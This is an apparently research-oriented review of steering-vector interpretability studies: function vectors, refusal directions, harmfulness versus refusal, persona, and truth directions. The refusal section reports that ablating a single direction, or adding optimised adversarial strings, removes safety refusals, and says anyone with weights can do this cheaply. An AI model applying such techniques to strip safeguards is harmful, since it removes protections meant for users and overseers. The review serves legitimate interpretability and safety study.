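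The comparison models show that a probe can read information that later computation does not use in this way. A probe decoded the current hidden bit perfectly in all three models, as expected, since the bit is printed at that token. But the edit redirected only the model that had learned to write traces, while the other two stayed at chance.

The result also held in the open model Mistral-7B. After the same training, the next bit agreed with the edited state 93% of the time in the quaternion version and 94% in the card version. The gaps in the two control tests were between 0.84 and 0.89.

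These tests gave the model a correct trace up to the edit. When Qwen wrote its own trace instead, agreement was 90% in the card version but 66% in the quaternion version, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set beforehand. These figures cover only runs with no errors before the edit, which were 77% of card runs and 46% of quaternion runs. In those runs, the final answer followed the edited state 85% and 72% of the time, respectively. This persistence adds only limited evidence, because once the model has written one state from the edited branch, it can read that state from the text in later steps.

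The main limit is that the setting is artificial. The researchers trained the models to write a particular variable at a particular token, and then found it there. An ordinary chat model may have no comparable register for harm or truth, and if it does, nobody knows its update rule. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without a known rule. It compares internal states by how the model responds to several possible later operations, such as inverting a relation or checking it.

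### Function vectors

The steering method in the comparison comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as translating the next English word into Spanish after "dog → perro, cat → gato". Todd and colleagues looked for the part of the network that carries information about which task the examples demonstrate.

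They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt with shuffled examples, such as "dog → gato, cat → perro", and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

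Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. The vector leads to different outputs for different inputs, so it can't be pushing the model towards one particular word. Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers a procedure the model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) supports this conclusion. It tested similar vectors, built by difference in means, on twelve tasks and six models. They tended to work best at early layers, often twenty or more layers before applying the model's own output matrix gave the right answer.

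Function vectors are therefore plausibly a state that the model computes from. Shih and colleagues first built one for the quaternion task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out examples, not far below the register edit's 80%. But its change to the activations was 2.2 times as large as the register edit's, and only 6–13% of that change's squared length lay in the register's subspace. The function vector therefore wasn't a direct copy of the register edit, although later layers might still have converted it into the same value.

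### Comparing the vectors with natural activations

The next experiments used ordinary language tasks and models without special training. If a function vector works by putting the model into the state it normally reaches during a task, then copying the real activation from a run with correct examples should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the real difference between runs.

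They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English words into Spanish. For each model, they used separate data to choose a task, a layer and a strength at which steering worked well. The test itself used 64 new prompts per model, each in a correct and a shuffled version. Every edit began from the shuffled version, and the score was

E = (average gain from the edit) / (average gain from the reference)

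The gain is the increase in the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. The wrong answer was another output of the same task, such as a different Spanish word, so just making Spanish more likely would not be enough. For the reference, the researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt after every layer from the chosen one onwards. This was bound to work because the final replacement copies the activation from which the model predicts its next token, so the result is useful for comparison with the other edits but is not evidence of where the model keeps the task.

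| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations at all later layers (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Real activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Real difference, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average real difference, enlarged in the same way | 0.61 | 0.09 |
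| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The function vector worked only when it was far larger than the changes in activation that the examples themselves produced. Replacing shuffled examples with correct ones typically moved Qwen's activation by 2.74 units, while the effective vector had a length of 210.80, 77 times as large. In Llama the figures were 0.78 and 20.22, a factor of 26. At the natural scale, the vectors had almost no effect, and neither did transplanting the real activation at that one layer. The register edit, by contrast, had worked within the natural range.

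In Llama, the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. None of the other directions came close to the function vector's effect, and the random one moved the model towards the wrong answer. Qwen was much less selective. A vector built for a different task did slightly better than the one built for the past tense, so there is little reason to call the Qwen vector "past tense", even though it changed the answers as intended. These results don't show a general difference between the two models, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

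### Where the natural state might be

The transplant may have failed because it was made too early in the network, which is a simpler explanation than the absence of a natural task state. The Qwen vector combines the outputs of heads in layers 16 to 18, and the Llama vector comes from a head in layer 13, but the researchers added the vectors and transplanted the real activations at layers 7 and 8. At that depth, the activations at the last token may not yet have represented the task, so there may have been little to transplant.

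An earlier experiment makes this explanation more likely. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took one activation from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new word and an arrow. They chose the best middle layer for each model. Across 18 tasks, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in view. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy was 100% for the past tense and 78% for English to Spanish, compared with 1% and 5% without the inserted activation.

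The receiving prompt can even contain examples of a different task. When Hendel and colleagues showed a model past-tense examples but inserted an activation from a run on "-ing" forms, the model produced the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. A natural state at a single layer can therefore carry a task, and later layers can apply it to new words. Shih and colleagues found only that an effective function vector doesn't reproduce the model's natural activation at the early layers where they steered. They acknowledge that the natural state could be at another token or spread over several layers.

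The researchers also tested whether the model quickly turns the added vector into a task state of its own. They added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the layers in between had already built a separate state from it, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. Later layers therefore seem to depend on the vector itself, which would make sense if the layers that read it come after those that normally produce it.

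### When the labels change

Shih and colleagues also ran a changed-task test on function vectors. They gave each model two arbitrary labels, 0 and 1, and specified in the prompt which one stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If the vector represented "correct answer", adding it should favour label 0 under one assignment and label 1 under the other.

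Averaged over the two label assignments, steering moved both models slightly away from the correct label. In Qwen, it shifted the margin towards label 1 under both assignments, by about 1.4 when label 1 was wrong and 0.8 when it was right. In Llama, it shifted the margin towards label 0 by about 0.5 when label 0 was wrong, and made almost no difference when label 0 was right. This rules out an abstract signal for correctness. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the vector means "give the past tense", since a model could follow that instruction without getting better at choosing between labels.

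In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct version with difference-in-means vectors. One of their datasets, NormBank, labels behaviour in a social setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed steering vectors from prompts in which these labels were options A, B and C, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that had raised C when C meant "expected" should now raise whichever letter means "expected".

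On average over four models, the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters after the meanings were reassigned. With the original lettering, they shifted the margin towards the target by 4.63. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", they still shifted it towards the old letters by 3.00, while the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. The effect on the old letters was the larger one under all five reassignments. This seems to come from where the researchers took the activations. When they computed the vectors from a point before the answer options appeared in the prompt, the shift towards the old letters fell by 98%.

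Steering vectors don't always fail in this way. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that rates everyday actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors followed the meanings more than the letters under every reassignment. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letters more in three of the models and the meanings more in Qwen. Gao and colleagues could not have told these cases apart using only the original lettering.

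## Refusal directions

Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A direction that researchers find by comparing the two kinds of request could therefore represent harm, a decision to refuse, or the wording of a typical refusal. Steering along any of these would change how often the model refuses. Experiments since 2024 have partly distinguished them.

### One direction in thirteen models

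Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from datasets for testing safety training and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the differences between the model's mean activations on the two sets.

In a chat model's prompt, a few template tokens follow the user's last word and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for each of these tokens at each layer, then tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector that did most to stop refusals when ablated and to cause them when added, while changing other behaviour little. The chosen vector also worked on new prompts, but this selection method favours a vector that controls the output over one that best represents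 harm.

The main test used 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. The researchers searched the replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had a second model judge whether replies to the harmful instructions were unsafe. Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore disable much of its refusal training with little compute.

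One steered model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusals often include such a reason, so a model that an edit had pushed into refusing would probably write one even if the edit had not made it represent yoga as dangerous.

The edit largely preserved the models' general abilities. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, all but two models stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores. However, the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Some of those questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Ablation also didn't always remove refusal. When the prompt included Llama 2's default safety instructions, the three Llama 2 models complied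 with only 4–23% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark.

Arditi and colleagues also measured activations along the direction without steering. In the smallest model, harmful requests produced high activation along it at the last token of the prompt. Adding a string optimised to make the model comply lowered this activation to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The request was as harmful as before, so the activation followed what the model was about to do more closely than what the user had asked for. Another possible explanation is that the string made the model misclassify the request as harmless. Arditi and colleagues tested only one such string, and they say that the direction's meaning remains unclear. They use "refusal" to describe what the direction does, and grant that it could represent "harm" or "danger".

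### Many directions with similar effects

A difference in means produces one vector per layer and token, but other vectors might work just as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation, scoring candidates on whether they controlled refusal and left replies to harmless requests alone. They found whole regions of directions that did so. Each region is a cone, the set of all vectors of the form

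λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors bᵢ are at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions they sampled from the cones worked poorly, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

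Two vectors at right angles often don't control separate mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, ablating one refusal direction weakened a second one in later layers, although the two were exactly orthogonal. The layers in between had evidently computed part of one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition than orthogonality. Ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They still found several directions that roughly met this condition, each weaker than the one before. Ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that they contribute separately to refusal.

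This is good evidence against a single refusal direction. It's weaker evidence that a model has several concepts of refusal, because the search used the same target replies for every direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) started instead from different reasons for refusing. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline. Some ask for hate speech or help with a crime. Others ask for something the model can't do, assume that it has a body, or leave out information it needs. One set contains harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed a difference in means on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

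In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions for unsafe requests resembled one another more than they resembled directions for impossible or unclear requests. Part of the similarity may come from the method, since ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting averages over prompts from the same harmless pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions would be the sides that meet at the harmless average, with a cosine of 0.5. One would therefore expect a cosine of about 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common beyond their difference from prompts that the model answers.

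The directions had similar effects despite these differences. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 100 harmful prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the model refused exactly half of each group without steering. Under strong steering, ten of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85% in all three models. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which worked in Gemma but had only a moderate effect in Llama and essentially none in Qwen. The share of prompts that the models handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, so steering made them refuse more but no better at choosing what to refuse.

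Once a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests can't differ much. But Joad and colleagues report that the two rates also rose together at lower steering strengths. If steering raised a graded estimate of harm, we would expect the model to start refusing harmful requests at lower strengths than harmless ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because the harmful requests that the model answered before steering may be exactly those whose harm it had failed to detect.

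The directions differed most clearly in how they made the models refuse. The direction from prompts that assume the model has a body made the models stress that they aren't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short, confused replies. Directions from unsafe requests led to moral judgements, or to warnings about harm and the law. The style of refusal varied while the tendency to refuse stayed much the same, which is difficult to explain if a refusal direction represents only a style of reply.

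### What ablation leaves, and what the directions share

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than addition did. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction from their general set of unsafe requests, the models refused far fewer unsafe requests. But they still refused about 30–50% of the prompts that were impossible, unclear or based on a false assumption about the model. So a direction can be enough to produce refusal in general, even if only some kinds of refusal depend on it. On a pool of prompts from all 11 sets, most directions, ablated singly, removed fewer than a fifth of the refusals. Ablating a direction computed from all the sets together removed most of the refusals, so the kinds of refusal share a component.

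The researchers looked for that component with sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. They examined the token just before the reply and ranked features by how much more often they were active when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. Some of the top features recurred across the 11 sets and formed a shared core. Many others appeared in only one or a few sets and matched particular styles or subjects, such as a terse "I don't understand" or a legal disclaimer.

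Steering with the average direction of the top ten features produced the usual rise in both refusal rates, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. Vectors rebuilt from the refusal features had cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original difference-in-means vectors, so these features account for most of the original directions. Different refusal directions therefore seem to be different mixtures drawn from overlapping sets of features.

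It's less clear what the shared features represent. A language model that labelled them from examples described several as being about harmful requests, prohibited content or disinformation. But some features got a label about harm on one dataset and a label about the model's abilities on another. A feature that is active for both a request to harass someone and a request to play a video can hardly represent harm. It might represent something like "I should not do this", or the start of a negative reply. Joad and colleagues note that reading activations just before the reply captures the model's commitment to respond, and may miss earlier features that describe the request.

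### Where the effect travels

If different vectors have the same effect, they may act through the same parts of the network. Cheng and colleagues tested this in small models by comparing a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one trained to make a set of desired replies more probable and the other to favour a desired reply over its opposite. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

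The researchers treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and scored each edge by how much it helped move the next-token prediction from the unsteered choice to the steered one. They then assembled the highest-scoring edges into a circuit. This circuit, with about 10% of the edges, recovered 85% of the steering effect when the researchers held every other edge at its unsteered value.

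Vectors with quite different numerical values act through largely the same parts of the model. Their circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas random circuits twice the size carried less than 10%.

The most informative result concerns attention. Each attention head has a pattern, which sets how much it reads from each earlier token, and values, which are the information it copies from those tokens. To freeze the patterns, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering at each step, saved the patterns, and inserted them into the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the steering vector's direct contribution to one kind of component.

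| Change to the steered run | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Freeze attention patterns | 8.83% |
| Freeze attention values | 64% |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47% |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17% |

The steered model thus refuses while attending to almost the same tokens, in the same proportions, as when it complies. The edit mostly changes the information that existing attention connections carry forward. If it worked by directing attention to signs of danger in the prompt, freezing the attention patterns should have weakened its effect much more.

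The circuit study can't establish by itself that the model decides whether to refuse before the layer where researchers steer. Steering changes nothing before that layer, so the circuits include only edges from there onwards. They show where an added signal goes, not how the model normally produces one. Some overlap between the circuits is also likely because all three vectors were added at the same layer and produced the same kind of reply. And attention values could carry a changed estimate of harm just as well as a decision to decline.

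Arditi and colleagues' analysis of adversarial strings helps explain what happens earlier, as the model builds up the refusal signal. They found that the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction read mainly from the user's instruction. With an adversarial string present, these heads shifted their attention towards the string, and their contribution fell. Together, the two studies suggest that where the model attends matters while it is building up the refusal signal, but much less afterwards. This conclusion is tentative because it combines results from different models.

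Cheng and colleagues also translated the vector's contribution through individual attention heads into the model's vocabulary. The top words included "never" and "wouldn", which fit a refusal, as well as "forbidding" and "malignant", which fit a judgement about the request. A vector computed from harmful and harmless requests may well carry both kinds of information, even if the model can represent them separately.

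### Judging harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for separate harmfulness and refusal directions instead of a single direction. They used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, because in these cases the model's response doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. They compared the activations for these requests with those for harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it accepts.

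At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The model may first represent how harmful a request is and then, over the template tokens, compute whether to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the later activations might also represent harm, in which case the model misclassifies these requests.

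To separate the explanations, they took a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test couldn't distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues then ran what amounts to a changed-task test, which they call a reply inversion task. They described the user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally a harmful request leads to a refusal, but here it calls for the affirmative word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with two requests:

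| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction passes this test. Adding it produces a refusal in ordinary conversation and "Certainly" in the inversion task. These are opposite kinds of reply, but both are appropriate to a harmful request. A direction that only promoted one of them would not produce the other. Later computation apparently uses the edited state as the current question requires.

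The refusal direction fails this test. With the direction added, the model generally still answered "No" about the cake request, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction elicits refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. However, "No" was already the correct answer, so a push towards that word would have had the same result. The bomb request is decisive because adding the direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", whereas making the request seem more harmful would have strengthened "Certainly". The hypothetical model biased towards apologies made the same kind of error when it replied "Sorry, not listed" about a dangerous request.

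A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary questioned whether a "No" in this task is a refusal, since someone who refuses would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that their "refusal rate" for this task is the share of "No" answers, and described the name "refusal direction" as mainly functional. They added that when the prompt doesn't demand one of the task's two answer words, the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes gives an answer similar to "No". The direction therefore makes negative responses more likely in general, not just one fixed word, and the context determines which response appears.

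*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction computed in one language also works in others. This is further evidence that the direction does more than raise the probability of English words like "Sorry", since a vector that did only that would not be expected to work in other languages.

Training can also change refusal while leaving a model's internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They also found that some prompts designed to get around refusal lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but reports that such attacks suppress both before the reply begins. More than one study therefore supports the separation, but it is less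 clear how often a model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful.

### Refusal and persona

A model's refusals also depend on the character it's playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was given opposite instructions. Adding this direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. The persona direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it can't have worked mainly by cancelling the refusal direction.

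The fall in Llama's refusal rate to 1.6% overstates how compliant the model became. Zhong and Li sorted its replies into refusals, bypasses and degenerate text, and found that 56.2% were degenerate and only 42.2% complied in some form.

Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes refusal, but that persona controls whether the refusal signal reaches the reply. Their main evidence is that removing the component along the persona direction brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%. But in that condition they removed the component at the same layer where they had just added the vector, so the second edit largely undid the first and would have had much the same result whatever the vector represented. Removing the component slightly later in the model is a better test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%, so later layers depended on that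 particular component of the edited state.

Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction back. This failed at an early layer but partly worked at a later one, where refusals rose to 42.8%. They infer that persona acts after the model has computed refusal. However, they added the persona vector after the early refusal edit, so it could only affect later computation. The experiment therefore doesn't show where persona influences refusal without steering.

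An edit to a later layer, in a direction quite different from the refusal direction, can override the refusal signal from earlier layers, so a reading along the refusal direction doesn't determine the reply by itself. It is unclear whether the edit represents a persona or just a strong tendency to go along with the user, because instructions to be compliant would produce both.

### Edits at the model's own scale

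Steering can have dramatic effects because it moves activations further than any real prompt would, or because it moves them everywhere at once. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided much of this problem by using the distance a single alarming word moves a model's state as their unit. They studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Adding one harm-related word to the end of a prompt, where it had nothing to do with the request, raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In many cases the model could pick out the stray word when asked about it in a separate chat, but it still refused more often.

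To isolate the internal change, the researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden". They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt with each word of a pair and subtracted one from the other. For prompt p and pair w, the difference can be written as

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the shift common to all combinations, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word pair, and I is what remains. Averaging over the full grid cancels A, B and I, which leaves μ. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the model studied most closely, the shared shift μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences and the word-specific part B for 15%. So words as different as "bomb" and "illegal" shared a good deal of their effect.

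The edit adds a multiple of this shift, μ, to the activations at the last two tokens of the prompt, before the model starts to reply. A multiple of 1 moves the activation as far as a harm word does on average. Subtracting half of μ from the version with the harm word and adding half to the version with the neutral word removes the shared difference between the two and leaves everything else unchanged. On new prompts and words in the 4-billion-parameter model, the subtraction lowered refusals by 8.0 points and the addition raised them by 8.6.

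Larger doses had larger effects in all eight models. Adding 1.5 times the natural shift to the original prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. When a harm word had been inserted, subtracting the same amount removed 41% to 92% of the rise in refusals the word had caused. Random directions of equal length changed refusals by at most 2 points. The researchers also enlarged a random direction until it disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. This took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose, and the random direction still had a smaller effect on refusals in every model.

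These changes are much smaller than the near-total control in other studies, but they are better evidence of how the model normally works, because real prompts move it along this direction by similar amounts. Not every successful steering vector works at its natural scale, and the function vectors described earlier had almost no effect at theirs. The studies differ in more than the length of the vector, however. Arditi and colleagues also added a vector as long as the average gap between harmful and harmless requests, but they added it at every token.

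It is harder to say what the direction responds to. Readings clearly differed between harmless and harmful prompts containing "kill", so it isn't simply detecting alarming words. When Zhang and colleagues added highly ranked words to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the added word as part of the request. That suggests the models were responding to their interpretation of what the user wanted. But words for a playful style, such as "whimsical", moved the models' internal state the opposite way and reduced refusals. This fits less well with the idea that the direction estimates harm, because a whimsical answer to a harmful question is still harmful.

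The edit changed more than the wording of replies. In the test with half the shift, the share of replies that gave users what they had asked for rose by about 7 percentage points when the edit lowered refusals and fell by about 8 when it raised them. If the edit had only added or removed an opening apology, this share would not have changed. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the steered models whether the requests were harmful, so their experiment does not show whether the shift corresponds to Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction or refusal direction.

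### A concept, a decision or a style

These studies give little support to the idea that refusal directions are a model's concept of refusal, because none of them tests whether the same directions affect how the model thinks about refusals by others. They all measure whether the model itself declines, except for the inversion task, in which the model answers a question about harm.

Refusal directions affect more than the style of a reply. Joad and colleagues found that the style differs between refusal directions, but the overall effect is much the same. The effect also carries over between languages, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it changed whether users got what they asked for.

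The refusal direction is best interpreted as a decision to refuse, if "decision" means only a state late in the model's processing that makes declining more likely. On this reading, the model estimates harm separately and earlier, and that estimate is one of several things that can cause this state. Others include missing information, a request beyond the model's abilities and a stray alarming word. This would explain why so many different vectors cause refusals, since any vector that activates the shared mechanism will produce one. It would also explain why the refusal direction fails a test about harm that the harmfulness direction passes.

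The "No" answers in the inversion task are the main difficulty for this reading, because saying that a bomb could not cause harm isn't a way of declining to help. The refusal direction may represent a broader tendency to answer negatively, which in chat most often means refusing. Researchers could test this by telling a model to write "Certainly" if it's unwilling to help with a request and "No" if it's willing. The direction should then lead to "Certainly" if it represents a decision to refuse, and to "No" if it represents a tendency to answer negatively.

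## Truth directions

A refusal direction concerns what the model is about to do, whereas truth is a property of the statements it reads and writes. Researchers can therefore check whether a statement is true and compare the result with the model's activations. Much of the later work starts from an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 models, reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023).

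### Making a model call a false statement true

Marks and Tegmark assembled sets of short statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The statements in each set follow one template, so the true and false ones differ in little except their truth.

They first used activation patching to find where a model might represent truth. The prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the Chicago run one at a time. Some of the activations that made "TRUE" more likely came from the city's name, and these probably just identify the city. Others came from the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the model's choice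 of label. A third group came from the last word of the statement and its full stop. These might represent truth, because the model has processed the whole statement by then but not the words "This statement is:".

The truth direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at this point. Marks and Tegmark computed it from bare statements, with no TRUE or FALSE labels in the prompt, so it is less likely to favour one answer word the way some of Gao and colleagues' vectors favoured particular answer letters.

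For the main test, they took the direction from statements about cities and their negations, and applied it to statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added the vector while the model read false statements and subtracted it while the model read true ones. The outcome measure starts from PD, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the normalized indirect effect (NIE) is

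NIE = (PD of false statements after the edit − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

An NIE of 0 means the edit changed nothing. An NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. When the edit is applied to true statements, the true and false statements are swapped in the formula.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the NIE was 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PD is normally −0.30 for false statements and 0.50 for true ones, a gap of 0.80:

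| | False statements, vector added | True statements, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| PD before the edit | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Change | 0.85 × 0.80 = +0.68 | −0.97 × 0.80 = −0.78 |
| PD after the edit | 0.38 | −0.28 |

If the model puts all its probability on the two labels, its probability of "TRUE" rises from 35% to 69% for the false statements and falls from 75% to 36% for the true ones, so the two groups' averages nearly swap. However, the NIE measures the shift relative to the normal gap between the groups. With normal averages of −0.03 and 0.05, an NIE of 0.85 would mean a shift of only 0.068.

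Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, reproduced the result on the same model with their own software, getting 0.88 and 0.98. They added the vector at two positions around the full stop, in every layer from 8 to 14. The vector is as long as the average gap between true and false statements, but up to seven copies can accumulate in the residual stream, so the total edit could be much larger than that gap.

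### Truth, probability and the word "TRUE"

True sentences also tend to be more probable as text. To check whether this explained their results, Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from text that states no facts, by comparing passages that end in a likely word with passages that end in an unlikely one. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on sets where true statements are the less probable ones. As a steering vector, it worked surprisingly well:

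| Source of the direction | Method | NIE, false statements | NIE, true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text without facts | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

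Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference in means did, but its direction steered less well than one unrelated to facts. How well a direction steers is therefore a poor guide to whether it represents truth.

The choice of test statements may explain the effect of the "likely text" vector. Among the Spanish statements, truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, so an edit that made a statement seem more probable could also make the model call it true. Negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", would have been a harder test. For these, the correlation is −0.89, because the most probable continuation of "does not mean" is the word's actual meaning.

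The experiment also asks for the label in only one way, so adding the vector should always make "TRUE" more likely. A changed-task test could end the prompt with "The opposite of this statement is:". If the vector makes the model treat a false statement as true, the model should now answer "FALSE", whereas a push towards the word "TRUE" would produce "TRUE" again. Such a push is less plausible here than in some other steering experiments, because the edit comes several tokens before the answer and the vector comes from text without labels, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

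### Statements with "not"

The best-known objection to truth probes comes from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they tested two earlier probing methods and found that these fail to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on statements containing "not". A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may have learned only that the city and the country are associated.

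They also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. Part of the difficulty is that several other properties coincide with truth in simple examples. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied to the problem with negation in 2024. They argued that models do represent truth in the same way for both kinds of statement, but that probes need two dimensions to find it. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, sets out the construction, which starts from separate differences in means for affirmative and negated statements:

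t_A = mean(affirmative, true) − mean(affirmative, false)

t_N = mean(negated, true) − mean(negated, false)

Up to scale, the sum t_A + t_N is a general truth direction and the difference t_A − t_N is a polarity direction.

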